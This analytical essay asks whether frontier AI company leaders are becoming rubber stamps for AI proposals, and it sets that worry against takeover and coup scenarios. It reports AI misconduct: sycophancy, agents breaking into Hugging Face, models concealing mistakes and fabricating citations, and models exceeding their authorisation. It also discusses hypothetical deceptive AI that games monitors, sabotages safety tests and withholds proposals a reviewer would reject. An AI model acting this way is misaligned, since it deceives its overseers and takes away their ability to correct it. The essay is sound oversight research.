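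People naturally and sensibly begin by delegating clearly defined tasks. When Anthropic studied 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, they said they could fully delegate between 0% and 20% of their work to Claude, especially tasks that were boring or easy to verify, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*. The risk comes later, when an agent has an excellent record and people start trusting it with less clearly defined tasks too, as OpenBrain's executives do with Agent-3.

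Success at crisp tasks is only limited evidence that an adviser is good at fuzzy ones. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 40% chance that an adviser is good at both kinds of task, a 40% chance that it is good only at crisp ones, and a 20% chance that it is good at neither. The adviser then succeeds at hundreds of crisp tasks. This practically rules out the last possibility, so her confidence that it is good at fuzzy tasks rises from 40% to 50%. Another thousand successes would not raise it further, because an adviser that is good only at crisp tasks would have succeeded just as often.

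The argument for extending trust is that ability at crisp tasks and ability at fuzzy ones usually go together. Companies promote good engineers to jobs that require strategic judgment for this reason, and a leader who believed the link was strong would start with a higher figure than 40%. But the way AI is trained is a particular reason to expect its abilities to be uneven. Developers can reward the right answer on a crisp task, while on a fuzzy one they often have to reward the answer that evaluators prefer, which may teach a model to be convincing. The same evaluators' judgment then serves as evidence that the training worked.

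For a related reason, Pistillo and colleagues expect human oversight to weaken as agents take on more abstract work. A person who sets an agent a task at least knows the goal, but once agents set research priorities, people may no longer know which goals the agents are pursuing and why. A bad decision at this level would also be harder to spot than a mistake in a narrow technical task.

### Advisers that please

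In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Requarth describes a study published in *Science* in March 2026 that found 11 leading models endorsed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and were more likely to come back for advice. They often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", even when the models only repeated the participants' own views.

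In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 95 participants explained why they preferred one AI adviser to others. The most common reason, given by 31, was that the adviser matched their own thinking, values or choices. A chief executive who can choose between several models, or adjust one until it suits her, may end up with the one whose advice least often contradicts her views.

A leader's status could make this worse. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), researchers told models how other respondents had supposedly answered a question. The models gave more weight to answers attributed to human experts than to those attributed to other language models, even though the supposed answers were right only half the time. *Who Has The Final Say?* (2025) found that GPT-4o, an older model, chose consistently between job candidates on its own but conformed when eight simulated colleagues disagreed with it.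 If a chief scientist begins by telling an agent what she thinks, it may therefore repeat her opinion with better arguments.

When an AI is sycophantic, the leader's own view prevails, so sycophancy by itself doesn't make the AI the de facto decision maker. It does remove an objection that might have changed her mind. An AI that agreed with her goals could still steer how she pursued them, as ChatGPT did with Krafton's chief executive.

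The danger can be exaggerated. Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that AI could severely compromise a user's independent judgment, for instance by confirming a one-sided account of a relationship. It found this potential in one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 of them. But most of those users were not running companies, and the figure covers only severe cases. Developers also try to train sycophancy out of their models. Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, and considers the results promising, but it didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

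### Whether executives would behave like the analysts

None of these experiments involved the head of a frontier AI company, and there are good reasons to expect an executive to be harder to sway. The analysts worked alone for about an hour on a fictional cooperative. An executive can take weeks over a major decision, has staff who will argue with her and answers to a board if it goes wrong. She often has a settled opinion before the AI says anything. Her options also tend to differ in ways that matter to her, whereas the analysts chose between methods of similar merit, where a little influence is enough to change the choice. Their final recommendation, the part of the task most like an executive decision, changed much less than their choice of methods.

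Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. The analysts were specialists judging work in their own field, while a chief executive has to approve work in a dozen fields where others know more than she does. Few strategic decisions have an agreed threshold like the cooperative's. Competitors give her a reason to be careful, since she could lose the lead through a bad decision, but also to decide quickly. She may consult the same AI every day for a year, which gives it far more opportunity to influence her than a single session would.

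High stakes don't reliably stop people from delegating decisions to AI. In a study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). Leaders of AI companies know more about these systems than almost anyone, but that knowledge may not protect them either. In a study that Requarth cites, people used ChatGPT to answer law school admission test questions, and those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately.

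The staff are probably the strongest protection. If five senior colleagues have each concluded that an agent's proposal is wrong, and each has a 60% chance of changing their mind after hearing its arguments, as the analysts did, there is a 92% chance that at least one will still object, provided they decide separately. But if all five first meet the question through the agent, and each has an 86% chance of adopting its preference, the chance that at least one will object falls to 53%. The rates come from a different task, and the calculation ignores colleagues' influence on one another, so these figures are only illustrative. They suggest that whether people form an opinion before or after consulting the agent could matter as much as how many people there are. According to HotNews.ro, Anthropic employees were already saying in 2025 that questions they used to ask colleagues now went to Claude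 first.

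## Which decisions AI makes at frontier companies in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured how much of their research is done by AI agents. They have disclosed less about AI's role in safety judgments, and almost nothing about the advice their leaders take from AI on strategy.

### The research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had led 26% of its AI R&D (AL4 on Epoch AI's scale) in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including the 26%, was at AL3 or above, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That leaves more than 64% at AL3, where a person still makes the decisions. Anthropic found no part of the work it measured in which Claude operated fully autonomously.

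Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that it used its own models to rate the work. If those models overestimate AI's contribution, the true share is lower. A constant bias would distort the level more than the trend, so the steep rise since February is probably real. Anthropic believes any frontier developer could reproduce the measure from its own data and have a third party validate it.

The figure doesn't show which decisions Claude makes. Only one of the six categories in Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes choosing what to work on, so Claude could lead a quarter of the work without choosing any research directions, or it could already be choosing many of them. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic has published only aggregate shares, and they want companies to report each category separately.

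Scripps News describes the person's role in the work behind the 26% figure as "mainly reviewing and approving", but Epoch AI's definition also includes correcting the agent's course, such as by changing the plan halfway through. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much research people approve without judging it.

Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment. The company wrote that direction-setting was "the only meaningful role a human played", by which it seems to have meant choosing the research question. Pistillo and colleagues define direction-setting more broadly, to include choosing experiments, so by their definition the agents had already taken over part of it. A person who chooses the question but not the experiments has to rely on the agents' tests for the answer.

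This project is some of the best evidence that companies have begun to hand over decisions, but it is far from enough to support the claim in Pistillo and colleagues' summary that companies increasingly hand off safety assessments and deployment decisions. In a footnote, they draw a more modest conclusion from the 26% figure, that people plausibly no longer have to make the detailed decisions involved in reaching a goal. In the body of the report, they treat decision-making as the least advanced part of handoff.

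The footnote and the body fit the evidence better than the summary does. An agent can choose a hundred experimental settings without having any part in a decision to deploy a model. But granular decisions can determine a result, as the choices of method could in Anthropic's experiment with analysts.

### What OpenAI's researchers decide

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people at the company still choose what to research and which results to follow up, and they decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs had grown notably by August. High-level planning remained a minimal share.

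OpenAI measured this output in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, which understates the importance of planning. If an agent writes a 2,000-token plan and other agents write two million tokens of code to carry it out, the plan is 0.1% of the output but determines what the rest is for. How often people step in is a better sign that they still direct the work. Over the six months before the report, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

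The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows that agents' ability to work alone depends heavily on the kind of work. The table also includes figures from the same research, as reported in TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success rate without human help |
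|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

TechRadar adds that agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments. The rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and OpenAI warns that the mix of these tasks may have changed as the models improved. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how well agents would make the decisions that researchers keep for themselves.

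OpenAI also asked its specialists where the core ideas behind its models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. According to the Russian-language article, researchers in post-training and safety said people had come up with all of them, though models had helped carry them out. Pre-training researchers had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas. Staff still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions, but one pre-training researcher wasn't at all sure this would last.

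OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly writes that AI had meaningful input into the design of the company's latest models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports this from a footnote to one of his posts. In the same footnote, he attributes the steep improvement in pre-training during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

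These accounts may understate AI's influence on the research agenda. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment often adopted the agent's arguments without crediting them to AI. A researcher who has discussed a problem with Codex for weeks may well remember the resulting idea as her own. She is more likely to be right about who approved it, but we can't infer from this whether the approver would have noticed a bad idea.

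Researchers at OpenAI also seem to consult one another less. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI writes that attendance fell in 2026 and that one team ended its office hours. The company counts this as progress because agents now solve the problems faster. But the visits also let a second person hear about an experiment and ask why it was being run.

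### Tests of research judgment

The chief scientist might be right to follow an agent's research judgment if it were better than her own, but researchers have only begun to test whether it is. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Setting a research agenda is harder because someone has to come up with the ideas, and often no benchmark can settle which is better.

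AI has also become good at reproducing published research. One benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results when given the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later.

Agents did much worse when the research was open-ended. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and authors who have spent months on a question may be hard to please. But that work also made them unusually well qualified to reject the results, an advantage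 a chief scientist rarely has when reviewing an agent's new line of research.

*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' taste in experiments with that of human experts, in an attempt to measure research taste more directly. Such a test helps a company decide how far to defer to its agents only to the extent that the test's questions resemble the company's own decisions.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

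The most extensive outside look at AI R&D in a frontier company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff also conducted about 15 interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty.

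Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

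The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers "remain in control of the process". That may be true, but METR set out to measure the speed of research and AI's contribution to it, not who controlled it. Even when AI only assists researchers, it can have a large influence on their decisions.

Readers can check little of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could reveal only how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The interviews also left out particularly sensitive topics. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped midway through the assessment.

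McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, which would make the risks worse. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it access to their models. They also report some disagreement within METR's team about the findings.

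METR's estimate suggests how much a company would lose if it stopped trusting its agents. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then without it Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice, which is 40% slower than now. In a survey of 101 members of OpenAI's research organisation, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months. Leaders can therefore reject a single proposal and lose little, but they would lose far more if they stopped using the system that wrote it.

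### Strategy

Public evidence about AI's role in company strategy is thin. The measurements from Anthropic and OpenAI cover research work. They don't show how often a chief executive asks an AI when to release a model or how to respond to a competitor, or how often the answer changes the plan. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, for example by surveying staff, and suggest sharing the results through confidential reports to governments.

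Leaders publish reasons for some of their decisions. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people and explains why the company has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. OpenAI hopes developers will use the measure to agree on safety standards. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki writes that the decision to publish "took some consideration", because the figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

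In both statements, people appear to be weighing a commercial cost against a safety benefit, and nothing suggests that an AI proposed either policy. But leaders could give the same reasons for a policy whether they thought of it themselves or took it from an AI's memo. Nobody has published records from frontier AI companies like those the court had in the Krafton case, so we can't tell whether leaders' strategic decisions at these companies would pass the counterfactual test.

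The Decoder reports that, of three possible futures, Anthropic places itself on the path to one where AI keeps making research more efficient while people retain control over its direction. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would direct at least 100 times as much work as before and would have to take much more of it on trust.

### AI's part in safety judgments

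Companies have disclosed more about safety. Agents help to build the tests for new models and analyse the results, while a few senior people decide what the results justify. The results reach these people through summaries that the company may not have checked thoroughly. At Anthropic, for example, monitors flag transcripts, AI condenses them, and people then read a small selection. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps".

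Some known failures of AI models would be especially harmful in this role. In September OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months. Models concealed mistakes in some of them and fabricated a citation in another, according to Scripps News. A safety report with a concealed mistake or a fabricated citation could mislead even a careful executive, although OpenAI's disclosure doesn't show this has happened.

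Even an executive who carefully read and understood every result of an alignment evaluation could still approve a misaligned model. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish the models a company uses from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

The agents succeed 29% of the time at building environments for training and evaluation, which suggests that people at OpenAI still have to fix or finish much of this work. The figure isn't specific to safety tests, but those tests need the same kind of environment.

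People can also accept a weak argument without any help from AI. METR (2026) found that the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and the granularity of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR published its criticism in May, about three months after the report.

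METR also objected that Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially without fully automating it. Its November assessment found roughly that pattern, with research moving about twice as fast even though AI mostly assisted people. This shows that an expert reader outside the company could find a serious gap in a safety argument the company had accepted, though it doesn't prove that the February conclusion was wrong at the time.

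A similar disagreement concerns one of the most important thresholds in Anthropic's policy, which is whether AI has dramatically accelerated the company's progress. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. Anthropic has announced only that it may cross it soon. If the company also had a significant lead over its competitors, crossing the threshold could oblige it to delay development, so whoever interprets the word "dramatically" could determine whether it has to. McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands.

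Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it was also considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more AI R&D. Pistillo and colleagues, who quote the passage, note that the company hasn't said which decisions. Such a rule would protect people's formal authority, but whether they kept real authority would depend on how much time and independent evidence the reviewers had.

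### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, of its latest models intended for release. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". The same month, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

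These decisions, like Anthropic's later delay of pre-training, are the best evidence that people at frontier AI companies still have real authority over what gets approved. Leaders stopped valuable training runs and gave up a release even though competitors might benefit, which they would not have done if they signed everything put before them.

But most of these refusals followed an incident, and harm that has already happened is much easier to recognise than a flaw in a proposal. OpenAI established its agents' likely role in the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before releasing the model. Even there, the public doesn't know whether AI summarised the results or recommended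 what to do.

People sometimes depend on AI to alert them to behaviour they may need to stop. In another incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, an OpenAI monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after that. The person had the authority to intervene and used it, but only because the monitor had flagged the behaviour.

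Pausing one model may also do little to slow the company's research. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure environments. Over the next week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and the total fell by only about 2%.

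OpenAI restricted Astra, the risky model, and kept its researchers busy. That is a good result if the danger comes from Astra alone. But if the problem is that agents produce more work than anyone can check, the restriction gives people no extra time. To gain time, leaders would have to limit the total amount of agent work as well as the models that do it.

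## How these scenarios differ from takeover scenarios

A restriction like the one on Astra guards against takeover more than against rubber-stamping. The two worries rest on different arguments, which have different weak points.

### The takeover argument

The usual argument that AI will take over has four premises:

1. Developers build an AI system with goals they didn't intend.
2. The system hides those goals while people could still correct it.
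3. It becomes able to defeat any attempt to stop it.
4. It uses that ability to take control.

*The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* defends a takeover scenario in which humanity permanently loses power by 2100, perhaps by going extinct. It argues that AI capable of this is practically possible, and that incentives and poor coordination will lead somebody to build it. It also argues that some of these systems will be misaligned, because alignment is hard and many developers may try to build them. Disempowering humanity would then help such a system achieve a wide range of the goals it might have.

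Dangerous goals may be uncommon. Training changes a model in small steps and keeps the changes that raise its score, so a model might learn to do roughly what its developers want before it is capable enough to seek influence on purpose. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) finds this reassuring but not decisive, because a model that seeks influence will also score well as a way to gain it. Once a model is sophisticated enough, a slightly stronger drive for influence may raise its score as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal. Christiano considers it very plausible that training will produce influence-seeking models by default, but says he doesn't know how often.

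People can also discover hidden goals, as they do with Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. But Christiano argues that if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining influence. Monitors work only while they have a knowledge advantage over the system they watch. Pistillo and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. People may also detect a problem and not act on it. OpenBrain's committee had heard the evidence against Agent-4 when it voted to continue.

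Christiano describes a catastrophe in which no single AI system has to be strong enough to overcome governments, rival companies and everyone with access to a power switch. Many separate systems run businesses, police forces and armies, and some of them seek influence but behave well while people can still punish them. Then a war or a serious cyberattack causes some systems to fail, the failures spread, and people can't recover because they depend on the same systems for everything else. This answers the objection that an AI victory seems to require one system that strong, but only for a world that has already delegated a great deal to AI.

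An AI that could win might still prefer to bargain or wait. In AI 2027, Agent-5 could perhaps launch a coup in December 2027 but holds back because people might still unplug it. This restraint is little comfort if human control obstructs the AI's goals, since it loses its reason to cooperate once nobody can stop it. An AI with modest goals, or one that wanted people to stay in charge, would have much less to gain from a takeover. The last premise therefore depends heavily on which unintended goals the AI has.

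### The rubber-stamp argument

The rubber-stamp argument also has four premises:

1. AI systems propose most of a company's important decisions.
2. The people in charge approve nearly all of these proposals.
3. They can't tell good proposals from bad ones.
4. Taking the decisions back would cost more than they are willing or able to pay.

Under the counterfactual test, AI is the de facto decision maker as soon as people routinely approve proposals they can't judge. This lasts because the decisions are hard to take back. None of the premises is about the AI's goals, so people can lose control even if no AI ever tries to take it.

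Christiano's essay explains how people could lose control without anyone gaining it, which he calls "going out with a whimper". He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure over short periods from goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which works, but trial and error won't show Bob whether electing Alice would help create the society he wants. Machine learning makes it much easier to achieve measurable goals but helps less with the others, so people increasingly get what they can measure. In this scenario, police forces reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors own ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they are influencing the world.

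Something similar could happen in a frontier AI company that trains agents to write research plans its reviewers rate highly. The plans become better at earning high ratings, and the chief scientist approves them all. What earns a high rating now determines the company's direction, although nobody chose high ratings as the company's goal and the agents needn't care about them. Christiano mostly has wider society in mind, but he writes that the same basic problems would occur within an AI lab if AI advances fast enough.

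He also expects there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. They really will be getting richer for a while, and informed people will disagree about whether the purposes AI serves are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well fed, educated and cooperative. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

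If AI can do the work better, both kinds of influence weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws that might otherwise restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen through gradual improvements in AI, without coordinated power-seeking by AI systems. People might become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which they call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until they can't meet their basic needs.

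Much of this is about societies, but the point about labour also applies to companies. Leaders of a frontier AI company need their staff, which gives the staff some power over them. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after intense employee protests. Protests would matter much less to a company whose research continued without its employees. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to stop investing in human skills they think AI will soon replace, which makes them more dependent on AI. The fall in junior hiring at Anthropic fits this prediction, although it might have other causes.

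### Where the rubber-stamp argument is open to doubt

As far as outsiders can tell, AI doesn't yet propose most of the largest decisions. Defenders of the argument can reply that it is about where handoff is leading. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier AI companies expect to complete handoff in 2027 or 2028. These companies have an interest in appearing close to a breakthrough, but their forecast also shows that they are planning for complete handoff.

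The pauses of 2026 count against the premise that leaders approve nearly everything. A leader might refuse proposals after an accident and still sign every one in an ordinary month. But if she can reliably stop the most dangerous proposals, she keeps real authority over them, and her routine approvals matter less. The argument that leaders have lost control therefore has to be made separately for each type of decision. A chief scientist who no longer reads experiment plans has not necessarily lost control of the company.

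People also judge many things they don't understand by their results. A patient can tell whether her knee still hurts without understanding surgery. Christiano accepts that this works for a while, because people can notice when a measure has become misleading and replace it. But he thinks fixing the measures eventually becomes too complicated for people, who then hand that over to AI as well. The disagreement is about whether people will get better at spotting misleading measures as quickly as AI gets better at satisfying them. Neither Christiano's essay nor Kulveit and colleagues' paper measures either rate.

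A single company could probably still manage the consequences of taking decisions back from AI. The rough calculation from METR's estimates suggested that Anthropic would be improving its models about 40% more slowly without AI, which wouldn't stop its research. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a much later stage, when people have delegated work to 100 billion AI workers. He argued that people could no longer go back, because they would have no other options and because the AI workers could clearly stop them. The first reason is enough for the rubber-stamp argument. A scenario in which AI workers would stop people from taking back control is a takeover scenario, even if people willingly gave them their position.

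Other critics think gradual scenarios leave out too much. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for gaps in the mechanisms they describe. A reader's comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* asks for more concrete scenarios and more empirical claims. This criticism applies less to the version set in one company, where a few executives follow written procedures and a researcher could in principle count what they read. But the later steps are vaguer. It is fairly clear how a chief scientist could stop judging research plans, but much less clear how this would lead to lasting harm if the AI had no harmful goals.

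### Would an aligned adviser warn people?

Suppose the AI is aligned with the chief executive, meaning it tries to do what she wants. She presumably wants to keep control of her company. If she asks whether her present habits will leave her unable to refuse its proposals a year from now, the AI should tell her the truth and help her change them. She can protect her own power without coordinating with anyone, and shareholders and officials can use their own advisers in the same way. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, credits Ryan Greenblatt and others with the point that aligned agents would naturally start working on the problem for the people they serve. He grants that gradual disempowerment is "perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem".

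Kulveit and colleagues take the firmer position that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* discusses "corrigible" AI, which acts as part of a larger agent rather than as an agent in its own right. One participant in the discussion thinks research on corrigibility would address the problem fairly directly. Another points out that Kulveit and his co-authors disagree, but finds it hard to tell why. They may doubt that everyone would get an AI that represents them, or they may think that people would lose influence even if everyone had one.

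An AI could be aligned with a company rather than with any person in it. If it pursues the company's market value or written mission, it may see the time the chief executive spends reading proposals as a delay, and it would have no particular reason to protect her ability to overrule it. If it is aligned with her personally, it will protect her power, but perhaps by reducing the board's.

Competition could also keep a company from following good advice if doing so would leave it far behind its rivals. Suppose two companies start level and their AI's capability doubles every four months. If one spends a month making sure its AI is aligned and then lets it work at full speed, it stays at 84% of its rival's level from then on. If it instead keeps people involved in every decision and progresses 10% more slowly, its AI's capability doubles 2.7 times a year instead of three. It falls to 81% of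 its rival's level after one year, 54% after three and 35% after five.

Staying in control harms a company less if it sets the company back once than if it does so every day. An aligned AI might limit this to a single setback by running daily operations without interference while preserving the chief executive's ability to change its goals or replace it. She would give only nominal approval to most proposals but keep real authority over the company's purpose. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to keep displacing people who resist handing over decisions. Someone who thinks the setback happens only once would expect such people to fall slightly behind but survive.

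A more basic difficulty is that she has to know her adviser is aligned. A misaligned one would also assure her that she was in control, much as DeepCent-2 reassures the Chinese leadership in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The objection is a good reason to think that relying on an aligned adviser would be fairly safe, but it doesn't help her find out whether she has one. Even an honest adviser might be excellent at engineering but poor at predicting how its advice will change a company over several years.

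*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, and that not doing so could be "a grave mistake", because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. The essay also suggests that society could respond to problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge, whereas it might notice the signs of a takeover too late. The essay's guess is that gradual disempowerment is ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misalignment or by extreme concentration of power.

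Responding to problems as they emerge would work well if people could recognise them in time. People are most likely to do so when decision-making shifts to AI systems over decades and across many institutions, some of which will handle the shift better than others. Inside one company, the shift might take a few months, and the people who needed to notice it would have stopped looking closely at what they approved.

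### Four combinations of AI and approval

An AI can be aligned or misaligned, and people's approval of its proposals can be real or nominal. The table shows the outcome of each combination.

| | Real approval | Nominal approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned AI** | People receive mostly good proposals and stop the AI's honest mistakes. | Results are good while the AI stays aligned and competent, but its mistakes get through. |
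| **Misaligned AI** | People stop the harmful proposals, though the AI may still act without permission. | Harmful proposals get through, and the AI can use them to gain more control. |

Nominal approval of a misaligned AI is clearly the worst combination. With an aligned AI, the main danger is that it designs a successor that turns out to be misaligned, and the same people approve the successor's proposals in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that even people who live comfortably have lost an enormous amount of human potential if they can no longer direct resources towards their own ends. Readers who care only about results may disagree.

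The two nominal cases look identical from outside. In both, the leaders attend the same meetings, receive equally polished proposals and sign nearly all of them. The results may also be the same for a while, because a misaligned AI seeking more responsibility has a strong incentive to do good work.

Real approval can look the same as nominal approval. A competent judge will reject few proposals if an aligned AI rarely makes mistakes, or if a misaligned AI withholds the proposals she would reject. The approval rate can therefore be close to 100% whether approval is real or nominal, and whether the AI is aligned or misaligned.

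A misaligned AI that holds back in this way is fairly safe while the judge stays competent. It becomes dangerous if the company gives her less time for review or replaces her with someone who knows less. The AI itself need not change, and it may have passed every behavioural test under the old arrangement. To tell the four cases apart, a company has to test the people who give approval as well as the AI, which the next section covers.

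### Why AI 2027 belongs to both types

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, nominal approval leads to takeover: the AIs become able to take over because leaders keep approving their requests.

This route doesn't require extraordinary persuasion. In a note beside the story, the AI Futures Project writes that the plot would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist. Many important people already believe that Agent-5 is trustworthy, and they have an election, job losses and China to worry about. By late 2029 in the story, people who still have jobs, including leaders, mostly perform "a charade" of doing them.

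If Agent-5 were aligned, the same careless approvals would lead to something like the later part of the slowdown ending. If it were misaligned but people could judge its proposals, it would have to escape or use force while they might still be able to switch it off. That would be a more conventional takeover story, and the AI would be more likely to lose.

Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar combination inside a company, which they call a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent influences the training of its successor and sabotages the tests that would reveal the problem. The company deploys the successor by mistake, and the next, more capable generation does the same. They think the cycle could begin without a sudden explosion in AI capabilities. Each turn of the cycle depends on someone approving a model based on evidence that the previous model helped produce.

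Christiano's essay also combines nominal approval with takeover. Influence-seeking systems flourish in the world of misleading measures he describes first, which can lead to a rapid breakdown in which people lose control completely. He adds a quieter ending, in which leaders find that they don't control their institutions "despite their nominal authority". A general might give an order and find that the automated army doesn't carry it out. In a pure rubber-stamp scenario, she might never discover that she lacked control, because she would only give orders that the AI had recommended.

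A company that prevented a takeover could still drift into approving its AI systems' decisions in name only. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that, for humanity as a whole, voluntary grants of power to AI are a major part of the problem even if we survive the faster and more dramatic dangers, and that people probably would not last long after granting that power.

### When a leader uses AI to gain power

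In a third type of scenario, the AI follows orders and the danger comes from the person giving them. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Forethought researcher Tom Davidson and his co-authors, examines whether a few people could use superhuman AI to seize power over a country or even the world.

A chief executive who wanted to seize power today would need help from thousands of people, many of whom could refuse or tell a journalist. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even history's worst governments relied on human cooperation, which limited what they could do. An AI workforce that obeyed one person would remove much of that limit. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could accumulate power undetected by using its best systems only internally, and that this could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or abruptly. They recommend rules on who may use such systems and a dedicated board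 to oversee their internal use.

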